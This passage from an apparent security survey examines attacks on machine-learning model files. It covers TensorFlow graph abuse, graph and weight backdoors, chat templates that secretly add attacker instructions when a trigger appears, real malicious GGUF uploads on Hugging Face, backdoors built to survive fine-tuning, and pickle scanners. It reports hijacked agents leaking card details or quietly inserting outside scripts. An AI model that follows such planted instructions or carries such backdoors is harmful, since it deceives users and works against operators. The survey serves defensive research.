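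Another group has run Zhu and colleagues' attacks, so there is better evidence that they work. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that runs a model and records its *system calls*, the requests a program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or a network connection. Ordinary inference needs few kinds of system call, so the detector has a list of expected actions and reports anything else. It caught all four TensorAbuse attacks during inference, with no rules written specifically for them.

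Four attacks are a small test, and Digregorio and colleagues' large test for false alarms covered only loading, so it does not show how often the detector would wrongly flag an ordinary TensorFlow model during inference. The detector also monitors only the operations that run. If an attacker put the file access behind a trigger, it would probably find nothing until somebody supplied that trigger. It would not catch the ShadowLogic backdoor in ResNet either, because matrix operations make no system calls and the detector does not check the model's answers. A test that checks only the answers would miss an attack that steals a file and returns the correct output.

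While developing the detector, Digregorio and colleagues noticed that a Keras file can bring in such a graph indirectly. A layer type called `TFSMLayer` loads a separate SavedModel, whose operations then run as part of the Keras model, bypassing Keras's safe mode. The Keras team confirmed the problem and already knew of it internally. Users who turn on safe mode therefore still need to check whether a Keras model refers to any outside SavedModel.

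### Whether the weights really stay unchanged

Graph backdoors are often described as working without changing the weights. Schulz and colleagues make this claim in their conclusion, but in their abstract they mention "minimal alterations to model parameters". The right description depends on whether "the weights" means the original tensors or every number in the file.

The edit leaves the loan model's weights θ = {2, 3, 5} unchanged, but the new graph also needs the constants 4 and 7 to recognize the trigger and 40 to change the score. The attacker has replaced (G, θ) with (G′, θ, κ), where κ = {4, 7, 40} is the set of new constants. A backdoor that only reroutes existing values might need no new constants, but most of the examples in this section need some.

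In Schulz and colleagues' language models, κ includes the vector that suppresses refusals. They calculated this vector from the model's internal activity on sample prompts, so it is a set of learned numbers, like the weights, but tiny compared with the rest of the model. κ can be much larger if the attacker embeds a whole second network as a trigger detector. Part of the backdoor is then in new weights, but the original tensors stay intact in both cases.

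What a defender finds therefore depends on which parts of the file they compare with a trusted copy.

| Comparison with a trusted copy | Result after a graph edit that adds constants |
|---|---|
| Original tensors, one by one | No difference |
| List of initializers in the outer graph | Shows new constants stored there, but not those inside nodes or branches |
| All nodes and constants, including inner graphs | Shows the added operations and constants |
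| Separate file of weights, if there is one | Possibly no difference |
| File that contains the graph | Different |

ONNX can store large tensors outside the graph file, as ONNX's *Python API Overview* explains. An attacker could then edit the graph without changing the weight file, and a digest of the weight file alone would still match. This is one reason Schulz and colleagues recommend hashing or signing the full graph.

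A difference between two graphs does not prove tampering, since ordinary optimization software also rewrites graphs and sometimes introduces errors. Schulz and colleagues cite tests of the ONNX Optimizer, a tool meant to make graphs more efficient, in which about 9.2% of optimizations caused a crash or an invalid model. Nearly 30% of the classification networks in those tests changed in accuracy. A defender who finds unfamiliar nodes has to work out which software added them, and may need the publisher's help.

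## Changing the chat template

A chat template T builds the text that a language model receives as input, so an attacker can write a change to the template as a sentence of plain English. The computational graph G and the weights θ process this text like any other, so neither has to change. An attacker who edits the graph instead has to express the change as calculations on numbers.

### What a template does to a conversation

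A chat application stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and some content. In a conversation of two messages, for example, the first might have the role "system", which is for the operator's instructions, and the content "Answer in one sentence." The second might have the role "user" and the content "Why is the sky blue?" Before the model can reply, the template has to turn this list into one continuous text, a step called *rendering*. The rendered text has seven pieces, in this order.

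| Piece of the rendered text | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| A marker that opens the system's part | Template |
| Answer in one sentence. | First message |
| A marker that closes the system's part | Template |
| A marker that opens the user's part | Template |
| Why is the sky blue? | Second message |
| A marker that closes the user's part | Template |
| A marker that opens the model's reply | Template |

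The text ends where the reply should begin, so the model continues it by writing an answer. Each family of models is trained with its own markers, and using the wrong ones can make a model perform worse or fail to reply properly. Publishers therefore include a matching template with the model. A GGUF file stores the template in its metadata, before the weights.

Real templates do more than add markers. They may list the tools a model can call, switch a reasoning mode on or off, or make room for images, which requires loops and conditions. In *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, a study for the security company Pillar Security, Fogel (2025) points out that models with such features often need their own template, which makes a malicious one somewhat harder to notice. For simpler models, the runtime may use a built-in template and ignore the one in the file.

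### Adding instructions under a condition

A tampered template T′ produces exactly the same text as the original T unless a certain condition holds. When it does, T′ adds the attacker's instructions. In the design that Fogel and colleagues tested, the condition is that the newest user message contains a trigger phrase, and the instructions p go at the very beginning, ahead of the operator's own:

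T′(m) = T(m) if the trigger is absent

T′(m) = p + T(m) if the trigger is present

Here the plus sign joins two pieces of text. Suppose the trigger is the word "sky" and p is a request to recommend a certain brand of sunglasses. The model would read that request before the seven pieces in the table. The user would still see only the question and the reply, because the rendered text goes to the model, not the screen.

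The rendered text does not show whether the operator or an attacker wrote p. Developers train chat models to treat system instructions as authoritative, so the attack works best when the model follows them as intended. Filtering the user's messages does not help, because the template adds p afterwards. Fogel says that the attack also evades output monitoring. That is plausible for a subtly false answer but too strong in general, because a malicious link or command has to appear in the reply, where a filter could catch it.

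The edit can be short. Fogel and colleagues added fewer than ten lines to templates that may be hundreds of lines long. Someone who read the whole template would probably notice the extra condition, but few users read templates.

### Templates that run code on the host

An earlier problem with templates was closer to the attacks on pickle. In May 2024, Patrick Peng disclosed a flaw (CVE-2024-34359) in llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF models from Python. The library rendered templates with an unrestricted version of Jinja2, so a malicious template could break out of the templating language and run code on the computer. The developers fixed the flaw in version 0.2.72. A *sandbox* addresses this kind of flaw by cutting the template off from the rest of Python.

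Like loading a file or running a graph, rendering a template can have two results:

render(T, m) = (text, E)

where E again stands for side effects on the computer. The 2024 flaw let an attacker control E, and a sandbox is meant to keep E empty. The attack that Fogel and colleagues describe changes only the text. It uses operations that every template needs, such as reading the messages, testing what they contain and adding words, so a sandbox has nothing to block. A runtime with the 2024 fix will still render the tampered template.

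### How often models follow the added instructions

Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model with both the original and the tampered template, with and without the trigger phrase. These four conditions separate the effect of the template from any effect of the phrase.

In the first experiment, each model answered 500 factual questions under each condition. The trigger was a polite request for precision, and the added instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy was 89.6% with the original template and no trigger, and 14.8% with the tampered template and the trigger. The tampered template or the trigger alone made little difference. The wrong answers were fluent and confident, such as the claim that the capital of Australia is Sydney. The researchers graded answers by exact match with a reference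 answer. This is an odd way to grade whole sentences, so the gap between the conditions is more informative than the percentages.

In the second experiment, the trigger was a request for references, and the added instruction told the model to include a web address chosen by the attacker. On average, models included a visible link in 90% of triggered attempts, a link in a comment that browsers do not display in 81%, and an encoded link in 67%. No model produced the address in the other three conditions. This was expected, because the researchers had invented the address, but it confirms that the added instruction caused the models to include it.

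The averages hide large differences between models.

| Model | Accuracy, original template | Accuracy, triggered | Visible link, triggered | Encoded link, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 71.8% | 19.2% | 39% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.0% | 7.2% | 85% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.2% | 0.2% | 100% | 80% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.0% | 67.6% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 75.8% | 4.4% | 100% | 100% |

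Fogel and colleagues argue that a model is easier to exploit the better it follows instructions, but acknowledge that they have not shown a causal link. The Llama models mostly fit this pattern. Qwen3-4B fits it less well, since it inserted the visible link every time but still answered two thirds of the factual questions correctly. The attack's success seems to depend on what the attacker asks for as well as on the model.

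The study also tests the attack on four inference engines, llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, though only three of the 18 models ran on all four. The attack worked on every engine, and success rates differed from those on llama.cpp by less than 5 percentage points on average. The largest difference was for Llama-3.1-8B, whose success rate across the three kinds of link was 58.0% on llama.cpp and 67.0% on vLLM. One would expect similar results, because each engine renders the same template into the same text.

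### Agents with tampered templates

An *agent*, a language model that can use tools such as a browser or a command line, can act on the added instructions directly. Fogel and colleagues tested three models on two public collections of simulated tasks. In AgentDojo, which covers banking, office work, messaging and travel, the attack succeeded if the agent carried out the attacker's goal. In Agent Security Bench, it succeeded if the agent chose the attacker's tool over legitimate ones.

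| Model | AgentDojo, triggered | Agent Security Bench, tampered template without trigger | Agent Security Bench, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 60.9% | 3.5% | 83.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.9% | 15.0% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.2% | 7.0% | 15.8% |

Without the trigger, the rate on AgentDojo never exceeded 0.8%. On Agent Security Bench, the agents sometimes chose the attacker's tool without instructions to, and for Qwen3-8B the attack raised that rate by less than 9 percentage points. Fogel and colleagues conclude that the attack hijacks agents reliably, which fairly describes the results for Mistral-8B but not for Qwen3-8B.

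Qwen3-8B writes out its reasoning before it acts. In about 46% of the failed attacks on AgentDojo, it reasoned only about the user's task, and in another 28% it ran out of tokens before it could act. It rarely refused. Fogel and colleagues therefore do not regard its lower attack success rate as a sign of safety, and they expect that more detailed instructions would raise it. The comparison between models is not entirely fair, because the other two received ready-made details for the tool call and Qwen3-8B apparently did not.

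The paper reports 3,868 episodes across the two tests. Running one model on all 567 and 400 tasks under four conditions would take exactly that many, so the total for all three models was probably higher.

Both collections come with defenses against *prompt injection*, in which malicious instructions reach an agent through material it reads, such as an email. AgentDojo's defense, which marks off outside text with delimiters, made no measurable difference. Two of the three defenses in Agent Security Bench barely lowered the attack's success rate on Mistral-8B, from 83.0% to 78.7% and 82.0%. The third, instructional prevention, lowered it to 36.2%, but the agent then failed all of its legitimate tasks. The defenses are meant for text that arrives from outside, whereas the tampered template puts its instructions in the system prompt, so these results do not show that the defenses work poorly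 against prompt injection.

Fogel and colleagues also tried the attack on two widely used agent programs, without modifying either one. The first, Browser Use, operates a web browser. In all four trials in which it reached a checkout page, it sent the test card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as normal. In three trials without a checkout, it sent nothing. The second, OpenHands, is a programming agent. When the researchers asked it to make a web application ready for production, it added a reference to an outside script and did not mention this in its explanation. They ran five trials with that request and five without it, and found nothing unusual in the five without it. The trials show that the attack can work in real software, but there were too few to estimate how often it would work.

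### Malicious templates on Hugging Face

For some time, no attacker was known to have used this method. In *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation*, Fogel (2026) counted about 2,600 distinct templates on Hugging Face in January 2026 but left open how many had been tampered with.

In *Trust at Inference Time*, a study by the software company Splunk, Hodgkinson looked for tampering in data from the same month, when Hugging Face listed 156,838 GGUF models. His program read only about the first 20 MB of each file, which is enough for the metadata. Merging duplicates reduced the data to around 1,200 distinct records and then to about 50 templates worth inspecting. He found no malicious ones. In some models, the template in the file differed from the one shown in the repository, but these differences had innocent explanations, such as a different target runtime. He called the risk "plausible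 but currently unexploited".

This is useful evidence that tampering was uncommon at the time, but weaker evidence that there was none. A malicious template would probably be rare and unlike the others, and the result depends on whether the merging preserved such templates. A program that reads only the start of a file would also miss anything hidden at the end.

Ten months later, a project called malspark did find malicious templates. Düzgün's *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026) reports that it scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on November 26, 2026. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) adds that the scan parsed 572,184 chat templates. The scan found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads by the following day.

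The account Mir2k uploaded two models with a Windows program appended after the last tensor. The program was a remote access trojan that could steal browser passwords and record keystrokes, among other things. The models still loaded and worked normally, because the tensor table in a GGUF file gives the position of every tensor and runtimes ignore anything after the last one. The SafeTensors loader would have rejected such a file, because the tensors have to fill it exactly.

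Like malware hidden in the weights, the appended program did nothing until some other code extracted it. The attacker used the template to get the user to run that code. The template added an instruction to start every reply with a command for PowerShell, the Windows command line. If the user pasted the command into PowerShell, it extracted the program from the model file and started it. This template had no trigger, so it acted in every conversation.

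Mir2k uploaded the models on November 22 and 24 with clean templates and replaced the templates on November 26. A check of the templates at upload would have found nothing wrong. People who downloaded the models before the change have the trojan on their computers, but not the instruction that leads to it.

The other account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model with no program attached. If the user's message contained the words "What is", the template added a fake system instruction for an agent to download and run a script. Düzgün could not obtain the script, so its purpose is unknown.

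Loading the model was not enough to cause harm in either case. A user of the Mir2k models had to run the command that the model printed. The timdedid models needed an agent with access to PowerShell and permission to use it, and the model had to follow the instructions. The "2400+ Victims" in Düzgün's title are therefore downloads, and he notes that Hugging Face does not count people. Cornelißen (2026) makes the same correction in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* and adds that nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected. The Mir2k models had 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads, and many of those probably date from before the templates changed.

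Hugging Face soon disabled all five repositories. By then the count had reached 2,807, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026). On November 29, Cornelißen found a copy of a timdedid model still available from Ollama's public library, with 173 downloads. Its digest matched that of the malicious file in Düzgün's report. Cornelißen's finding independently confirms that the file was circulating, but not Düzgün's analysis of what the trojan does.

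According to Faisal, the scan covered 226,310 GGUF repositories, so about one in 45,000 was malicious. That rate could have been different at another time, because the two accounts had uploaded all five models within the previous week and the scan would have missed any that Hugging Face had already removed. A scan is also more likely to detect an instruction to run a script than one to give slightly wrong answers.

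An undated audit called *Canary* claims to have found many more cases, with 24 malicious templates among about 185,000 GGUF models and no false positives. It may use a broader definition, since it also looks for templates that suppress content or react to what the user typed. Without an independent check, it is hard to say how many of the 24 were attacks.

Even so, if Düzgün's analysis of the five models from November is right, MITRE's grade of "Demonstrated" for this technique is out of date and should be "Realized".

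### Who should check templates

Fogel and colleagues reported the problem to two companies in June 2025. Hugging Face decided that it was a matter of how its website displays templates, not a vulnerability. It planned no immediate changes but said it would consider the report in future designs. LM Studio, which makes a desktop program for running models, replied that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download and deciding which to trust.

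Pillar Security (2025) objected that this leaves an "accountability gap", largely because users could not easily see which template they were running. Fogel found that Hugging Face's website showed only the template from the first GGUF file in a repository. An attacker could put a clean template in that file and a malicious one in another quantized version, so a careful user might review one template and run another. LM Studio loaded templates automatically and did not show them in its model browser. A 2026 conference talk listed by OWASP (2026), a non-profit organization for software security, goes further and argues that the hub itself "launders trust".

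The platforms' position has some merit, because companies often change templates for good reasons, such as adding their own instructions or safety rules, and a platform cannot always tell which instructions a user wants. But this does not justify showing one file's template as if it applied to all of them, since users can hardly take responsibility for a program they cannot see. Pillar has a commercial interest in the dispute because it sells a product that flags malicious templates, but the problem with the display does not depend on Pillar's motives.

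Hugging Face acts once it knows of an attack. In November 2026, it disabled the five repositories for breaching its content policy. Finding tampered files in advance is harder. Cornelißen notes that, according to Hugging Face's documentation, the site's malware scan covers only files under 2 GB. A model with 9 billion parameters, like one of Mir2k's, takes up about 4.5 GB even at 4 bits per weight.

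Fogel and colleagues would rather control who writes templates than restrict what templates can do, partly because templates can also make a model safer. They wrote templates that remove fake role markers from a user's message and label the message as untrusted. Combined with a safety-oriented system prompt, these templates raised the refusal rate for harmful requests by about 12 percentage points on average across seven models, with almost no refusals of harmless questions. The benefit varied by model, and Llama 3.1 refused fewer harmful requests with both the templates and the system prompt (63%) than with the system prompt alone (73%).

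## What an attacker gains and gives up at each layer

An attacker can tamper with a chat template by adding a few lines of text, but a defender can undo the change by restoring the original. Poisoning the weights usually takes more work and has less predictable results, but it leaves no line that a defender can find and delete. The table shows these trade-offs for all four parts of the artifact and for the training data, which lies outside it.

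| Layer | Access the attacker needs | Cost to the attacker | How exactly the attacker can specify behavior | Can it reach the host computer? | Can a reader of the file see the change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | A way to get examples into the training set | Writing the examples; no control over the result | Loosely, by example | Only through an application that acts on the output | No; the evidence is in the data |
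| Weights | A copy of the model, and users for the altered copy | Computing power, skill and sometimes lost quality | One fact quite exactly, other behavior loosely | Only through an application that acts on the output | No |
| Loading program | A file in a format that has one, and users for it | A few opcodes | Exactly, as code | Yes, directly | Yes, with a tool that lists opcodes |
| Graph | A copy of the file or its source code, and users for it | Usually a few nodes or lines of code | Exactly, for anything the attacker can express as a calculation | In some formats, such as TensorFlow's | Yes, though its purpose may be unclear |
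| Template | A copy of the file, and users for it | A few lines of text | Exactly for the trigger, loosely for the reply | Through a flawed runtime, an agent or a persuaded user | Yes, as ordinary text |

### Access and cost

Anyone can download a public model, edit it and upload the result, but it is harder to get people to use the altered copy instead of the original, which is why PoisonGPT relied on a misspelled name. Someone who poisons public training data does not have this problem, because the backdoor may end up in the official release if a developer collects the poisoned documents. But the attacker cannot choose which developer collects them, and cannot test the model before its release.

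Fogel and colleagues rate template tampering as cheap, and poisoning at training time as expensive and dependent on access to the training process. Their rating of poisoning is fair for an attacker who retrains a model, but less so for one who plants documents on the web, because writing 250 documents, the number that sufficed in Souly and colleagues' experiment, costs very little.

Graph backdoors can also be small and add little running time. Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, built twelve kinds of backdoor into the source code of an image classifier. Ten of them needed between 6 and 22 extra lines of code, and the other two needed more than 100. Eleven slowed the model by 3.5% to 8%, but the twelfth made it take about 115 times as long, a slowdown anyone would notice.

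Retraining a model to misbehave takes more preparation. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) put a backdoor in three Qwen models that work as programming agents. They trained the models to respond to a trigger, a short comment in a piece of code, by issuing a command that uploads a file of credentials to the attacker. The training used 2,345 pairs of examples, each showing the same situation with and without the trigger.

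The backdoor worked in 100% of the main tests, but it made the largest model, with 30 billion parameters, much worse at programming. The share of tasks it solved in SWE-bench Lite, a standard collection of programming problems, fell from 33.7% to 6.7%. A developer who ran that benchmark before adopting the model would probably reject it. The two smaller models' scores could not fall because their clean versions had solved none of the tasks.

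### Precision and reach

A rule added to a model's graph runs exactly as written. All twelve of Langford and colleagues' backdoors worked on 100% of triggered images without lowering accuracy on clean ones. When the researchers trained networks with and without a backdoor from the same random starting point, the finished weights were bit-for-bit identical. HiddenLayer points out that in a language model, the added logic can replace particular tokens as the model produces them.

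A template's condition is just as exact, but the result depends on whether the model follows the added instruction. In exchange, the attacker can describe the behavior in ordinary language and leave the details to the model. One template can also hold several triggers, each with its own instruction. Fogel and colleagues note that a single file could therefore target different groups, such as shoppers and programmers.

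Exact rules work best for triggers that are easy to test for, such as a phrase or a pattern of pixels. A rule for "the user seems worried about money" would be hard to write as a short calculation, so an attacker would probably have to embed a second trained network in the graph. Poisoned weights are less exact, but they can respond to a topic because the model has already learned to recognize topics.

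The loading program is the obvious choice for stealing files or passwords. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the poisoned model only wrote the command to upload the credentials, and an agent would have to run it. Removing the agent's network access would stop the theft but leave the backdoor in place.

### Whether readers notice

The last column of the table covers what a reader could see, which may differ from what a reader notices. Childress and colleagues attribute a 37% detection rate for added branches to professional reviewers, but the figure comes from Langford and colleagues, whose 11 participants came from a university's computer science department and included five undergraduates.

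The participants had two minutes to examine each model definition, knowing it might contain a backdoor. They found the backdoor in about 37% of 30 attempts with backdoored models. They also suspected something harmless in 10 of 25 attempts with clean models, often because a technique was unfamiliar or the code contained unexplained numbers. Langford and colleagues describe the results as anecdotal because the study was small. A careful reviewer with more time might do much better, especially with the original code for comparison.

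An inspector who misses a branch added to the model's instructions can still find it later with a better tool and remove it. With poisoned weights, an inspector may establish that something is wrong and still not know which numbers to change.

### Which changes survive later processing

People usually change a downloaded model before using it. They may fine-tune it, compress it or convert it to another format, and any of these steps can accidentally remove an attack. The next table shows what happens to an attack at each layer, assuming the attacker changed only that layer. M marks results that researchers have measured in at least some models, and D marks results deduced from how the formats and tools work. "Re-export" means loading the weights into a trusted copy of the architecture's source code and generating a new graph from it.

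| Layer | Fine-tuning on clean data | Retraining from scratch | Quantization | Conversion to SafeTensors | Re-export from trusted architecture code | Replacement of the template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Weakens or removes it (M) | Brings it back if the poisoned data is still in use (D) | Probably survives (D) | Survives (D) | Survives (D) | Survives (D) |
| Weights | Weakens or removes it, unless the attacker prepared for this (M) | Removes it (M) | Ordinary backdoors probably survive (D); some attacks take effect only now (M) | Survives (D) | Survives (D) | Survives (D) |
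| Loading program | Runs first; saving the model usually drops it (D) | Removes it, if nobody opens the old file (D) | May run first; the new file usually lacks it (D) | May run first; the new file lacks it (D) | May run first; the new file lacks it (D) | Survives (D) |
| Graph | Survives (M) | Survives if the architecture stays the same (M) | Probably survives (D) | Removes it from the file (D) | Removes it (D) | Survives (D) |
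| Template | Survives if the user keeps the template (D) | Survives if the user keeps the template (D) | Survives if the tool copies the template (D) | Survives if the user copies the template file (D) | Survives if the user keeps the template (D) | Removes it (D) |

No single step removes every kind of attack. Retraining from scratch takes by far the most compute, and it discards poisoned weights but can leave a malicious architecture in place. Re-exporting from trusted code takes little compute and replaces the architecture, but it keeps the poisoned weights. A user who does both still has the old template unless they replace it too.

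Several of the deduced cells depend on how the user carries out the step. Converting a pickle file to SafeTensors normally means opening it first, so the loading program can attack the computer that does the conversion. Any edits it makes to the weights in memory carry over to the new file. Saving a model normally drops the attacker's code, but Sticky Pickle copies itself into newly saved pickle files.

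SafeTensors cannot store a graph, so an added branch cannot enter the new file. But if the branch is in the architecture's source code, as in Langford and colleagues' attack, the user may restore the backdoor by running that code with the converted weights. Re-exporting avoids this only if the source code and the export software are trustworthy. A compromised compiler could add the branch again.

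The quantization column is the hardest to predict. A backdoor spread over many weights should usually survive rounding, much as the model's ordinary abilities do. A graph branch that tests for an exact value might fail if rounding changes that value. In the clearest measured case, the attacks by Egashira and colleagues, quantization switched the bad behavior on.

### Fine-tuning an image classifier

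Ring and Divyanshu (2025), in *Persistent Backdoors*, a study for HiddenLayer, compared a graph backdoor and a weight backdoor in the same small network. The network decided whether a photograph contained a person, and both backdoors were meant to make it answer "no person" when there was a red square in the corner. For the graph backdoor, they had ChatGPT add the rule to the model's source code. For the weight backdoor, they fine-tuned the model on data in which 30% of the pictures of people had a red square and the wrong label. They then fine-tuned both versions on clean data, as an ordinary user might.

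| Model | Accuracy on clean images | Triggered images that got the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.77% | 36.16% |
| Graph backdoor | 76.77% | 100% |
| Graph backdoor after clean fine-tuning | 77.43% | 100% |
| Weight backdoor | 67.39% | 73.82% |
| Weight backdoor after clean fine-tuning | 77.32% | 35.68% |

After fine-tuning, the weight backdoor had no measurable effect left, given that the original model, which had no backdoor, already gave the attacker's answer for 36.16% of the triggered images. Ring and Divyanshu write that the backdoor lost more than half of its effect, which understates the loss they measured.

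The comparison is not quite fair, however, because the weight backdoor was poor from the start. It worked on only 74% of triggered images and lowered accuracy by more than nine percentage points, while Gu and colleagues' digit networks did far better on both measures. A better weight backdoor might have lasted longer. Ring and Divyanshu also tested only one small network. The result for the graph is still easy to believe, because fine-tuning adjusts weights and the added rule had no weights to adjust.

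The graph backdoor also kept working after Ring and Divyanshu converted the model to ONNX and then to TensorRT, Nvidia's format for fast inference. Both formats store a graph, so the conversion preserved the rule.

An earlier test by Bober-Irizar and colleagues supports the same conclusion, with a stronger weight backdoor for comparison. They put backdoors in models that recognized German traffic signs, then fine-tuned the models on a smaller set of Belgian signs. The backdoor from poisoned data faded gradually. Another that the attacker made by editing the weights by hand disappeared after a single pass through the new data. The architectural backdoor continued to work.

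### Retraining from scratch

Retraining from scratch replaces all the weights with random numbers and trains the network again. Bober-Irizar and colleagues made three backdoored versions of VGG-11 for recognizing everyday objects, each with a success rate above 90%. They then reset the weights and trained the networks to recognize celebrities' faces, repeating the process 50 times for each attack. Networks whose original weights had been poisoned or edited reacted to the trigger no more than networks that had never had a backdoor. The architectural backdoor still reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing.

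Architectural backdoors are not always permanent. A few passes of training on clean data undid all the realistic ones from Bober-Irizar and colleagues' automatic search. Even their handmade design could in principle fail if its detector reacted to clean images during training and the network learned to compensate.

Langford and colleagues closed this gap with a design that no choice of weights can undo. In simplified form, the network computes

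f*(x) = f(x) × (1 − d(x))

where d(x) is 1 if the trigger is present and almost always 0 otherwise. With the trigger, the output is zero whatever f has learned. Training cannot correct this, because multiplying by zero also blocks the signal that would tell the network how to adjust its weights. The guarantee applies only while the architecture stays the same. When the researchers put small trainable layers before and after the model, the first layer changed the input enough to disrupt the trigger, with at most a minor loss of accuracy.

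According to Childress and colleagues, Langford and colleagues' backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time after clean retraining on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, while the success rate of a BadNets backdoor fell below 2%. These figures are harder to confirm because neither appears in the results of the February 2024 version of Langford and colleagues' paper. Those experiments mainly used CIFAR-10, a much smaller collection, and did not include retraining on ImageNet. The figures may come from the version that Langford and colleagues (2025) published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

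The two percentages are weak evidence until somebody traces their source. The conclusion they support does not depend on them, because Bober-Irizar and colleagues measured the same contrast directly and the formula explains it.

### Further training of language models

Few users can afford to retrain a large language model from scratch, so the practical question is whether a backdoor survives the training that developers add later. The best-known study of safety training is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024). As Zhan and colleagues summarize it, models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code kept the behavior through reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. In one configuration, the models wrote slightly more insecure code afterwards, possibly by chance or because they had become more capable.

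Zhan and colleagues' own experiments are much more recent but concern training for a task, not for safety. They trained the three backdoored programming models as an unsuspecting developer might, first by fine-tuning on examples of successful work and then by reinforcement learning that rewarded fixing software problems. They also tested a second version of each model, which the attacker had prepared to withstand this training.

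| Model size | Ordinary backdoor: success after fine-tuning | Ordinary backdoor: success after reinforcement learning | Prepared backdoor: success after fine-tuning | Prepared backdoor: success after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion parameters | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion parameters | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning reduced the ordinary backdoor's success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20%, and reinforcement learning then changed it very little. In a separate test with the trigger near the start of the task, the rate for the largest model rose from 6% to 12%, but each figure is based on only 100 attempts, so the increase could easily be chance. Neither stage showed the models the trigger, so neither directly discouraged the malicious command, and the drop during fine-tuning was a side effect of learning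 something else.

A standard approximation shows how an attacker can reduce those losses. Let B(θ) measure how unlikely the model is to give the malicious output when it sees the trigger, so that a low value means a strong backdoor. Let C(θ) be the error that the developer's clean training tries to reduce. After one small training step of size η,

B(θ_new) ≈ B(θ) − η ∇B(θ)·∇C(θ)

where ∇ gives the direction in which each quantity rises fastest. If the two directions conflict, their product is negative and clean training weakens the backdoor. If they agree, clean training strengthens it. An attacker can therefore start with a stronger backdoor, adjust the model so that the two directions conflict less, or do both. The prepared versions did both, without access to the developer's training data, although the attacker did know what kind of task the developer had in mind.

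*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) uses a related idea and reports more than 99% persistence through several rounds of fine-tuning in models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. Zhan and colleagues' best result was 76%, but the tasks, triggers and training differ, so the two figures do not show which method is better. Both studies show that a user cannot rely on fine-tuning to clean a suspicious model, because the attacker may have planned for it.

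## Scanners, restricted loaders and safer file formats

Users cannot count on fine-tuning or conversion to remove an attack, so they need to detect it before they load the model or prevent the attacker's code from running. Scanners try to detect the attack, and restricted loaders try to block the code. The SafeTensors format stores no loading program. None of these defenses requires a trusted copy of the model for comparison. Nearly all the published tests concern pickle.

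### Lists of forbidden and permitted callables

A typical pickle scanner finds the pickle program inside the model file, identifies the callables that the program imports, and checks their names against a list. ModelScan uses a denylist and flags any callable on it. Fickling, from Trail of Bits, uses an allowlist of harmless callables and flags anything else. PickleScan, which Hugging Face runs on uploaded files, combines the two approaches.

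A denylist is never complete. Kellas and colleagues tested ModelScan on 252 benign and 84 malicious files, and it missed nine of the malicious ones. Five of the nine used callables that were not on the list. Three loaded more content while they ran, which ModelScan could not read in advance. The last contained more than one STOP opcode, and ModelScan stopped reading at the first. Loading that file normally would not have run its malicious part, but another malicious pickle could have used it.

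Judging callables by name also causes false alarms. Qin and colleagues collected a sample of recent repositories in which Hugging Face had scanned 8,859 pickle files, marking 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". They inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were versions of YOLO that were rebuilt with `getattr`, a lookup function for which Zhao and colleagues had also found only harmless uses. About a third of the scanned files carried warnings, which gives users good reason to ignore the warnings.

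Scanners can also fail to find the pickle program. PyTorch can open pickle programs in several kinds of archive, and a scanner that searches with its own code may fail on an archive that PyTorch would open. Liu and colleagues built files to exploit this difference. Qin and colleagues later tried seven of them on ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling, and none of the three scanners could analyze any of the files.

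Studies of scanners often summarize their results in an *F1 score*, which penalizes both missed attacks and false alarms:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of malicious files that the scanner flags, FP the number of benign files it flags, and FN the number of malicious files it misses. The table gives results from Qin and colleagues, who tested scanners, including their own, DITTO, on 959 benign and 92 malicious files. The error rates and F1 scores cover only the files that each scanner could analyze.

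| Scanner | Files analyzed | Benign files flagged | Malicious files missed | F1 | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.776 | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.382 | 0.21 |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.147 | 0.25 |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 0.966 | 4.21 |

ModelScan raised no alarm for 16 of the 92 malicious files, because it missed seven and could not analyze nine others. Excluding those nine makes it look more effective than it was. Fickling, by contrast, flags almost every real model, safe ones included, because its allowlist permits only a few basic Python types and almost every model imports something from a machine learning library.

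### Tracing a file in a sandbox

Some scanners load the file in an isolated environment, or sandbox, and record what it does. ModelTracer, by Casey and colleagues, records system calls and raises an alarm if the file starts another program, opens a network connection or changes a file's permissions. The method does not depend on the names of callables, so renaming or hiding a call does not help an attacker if the call still results in one of these actions.

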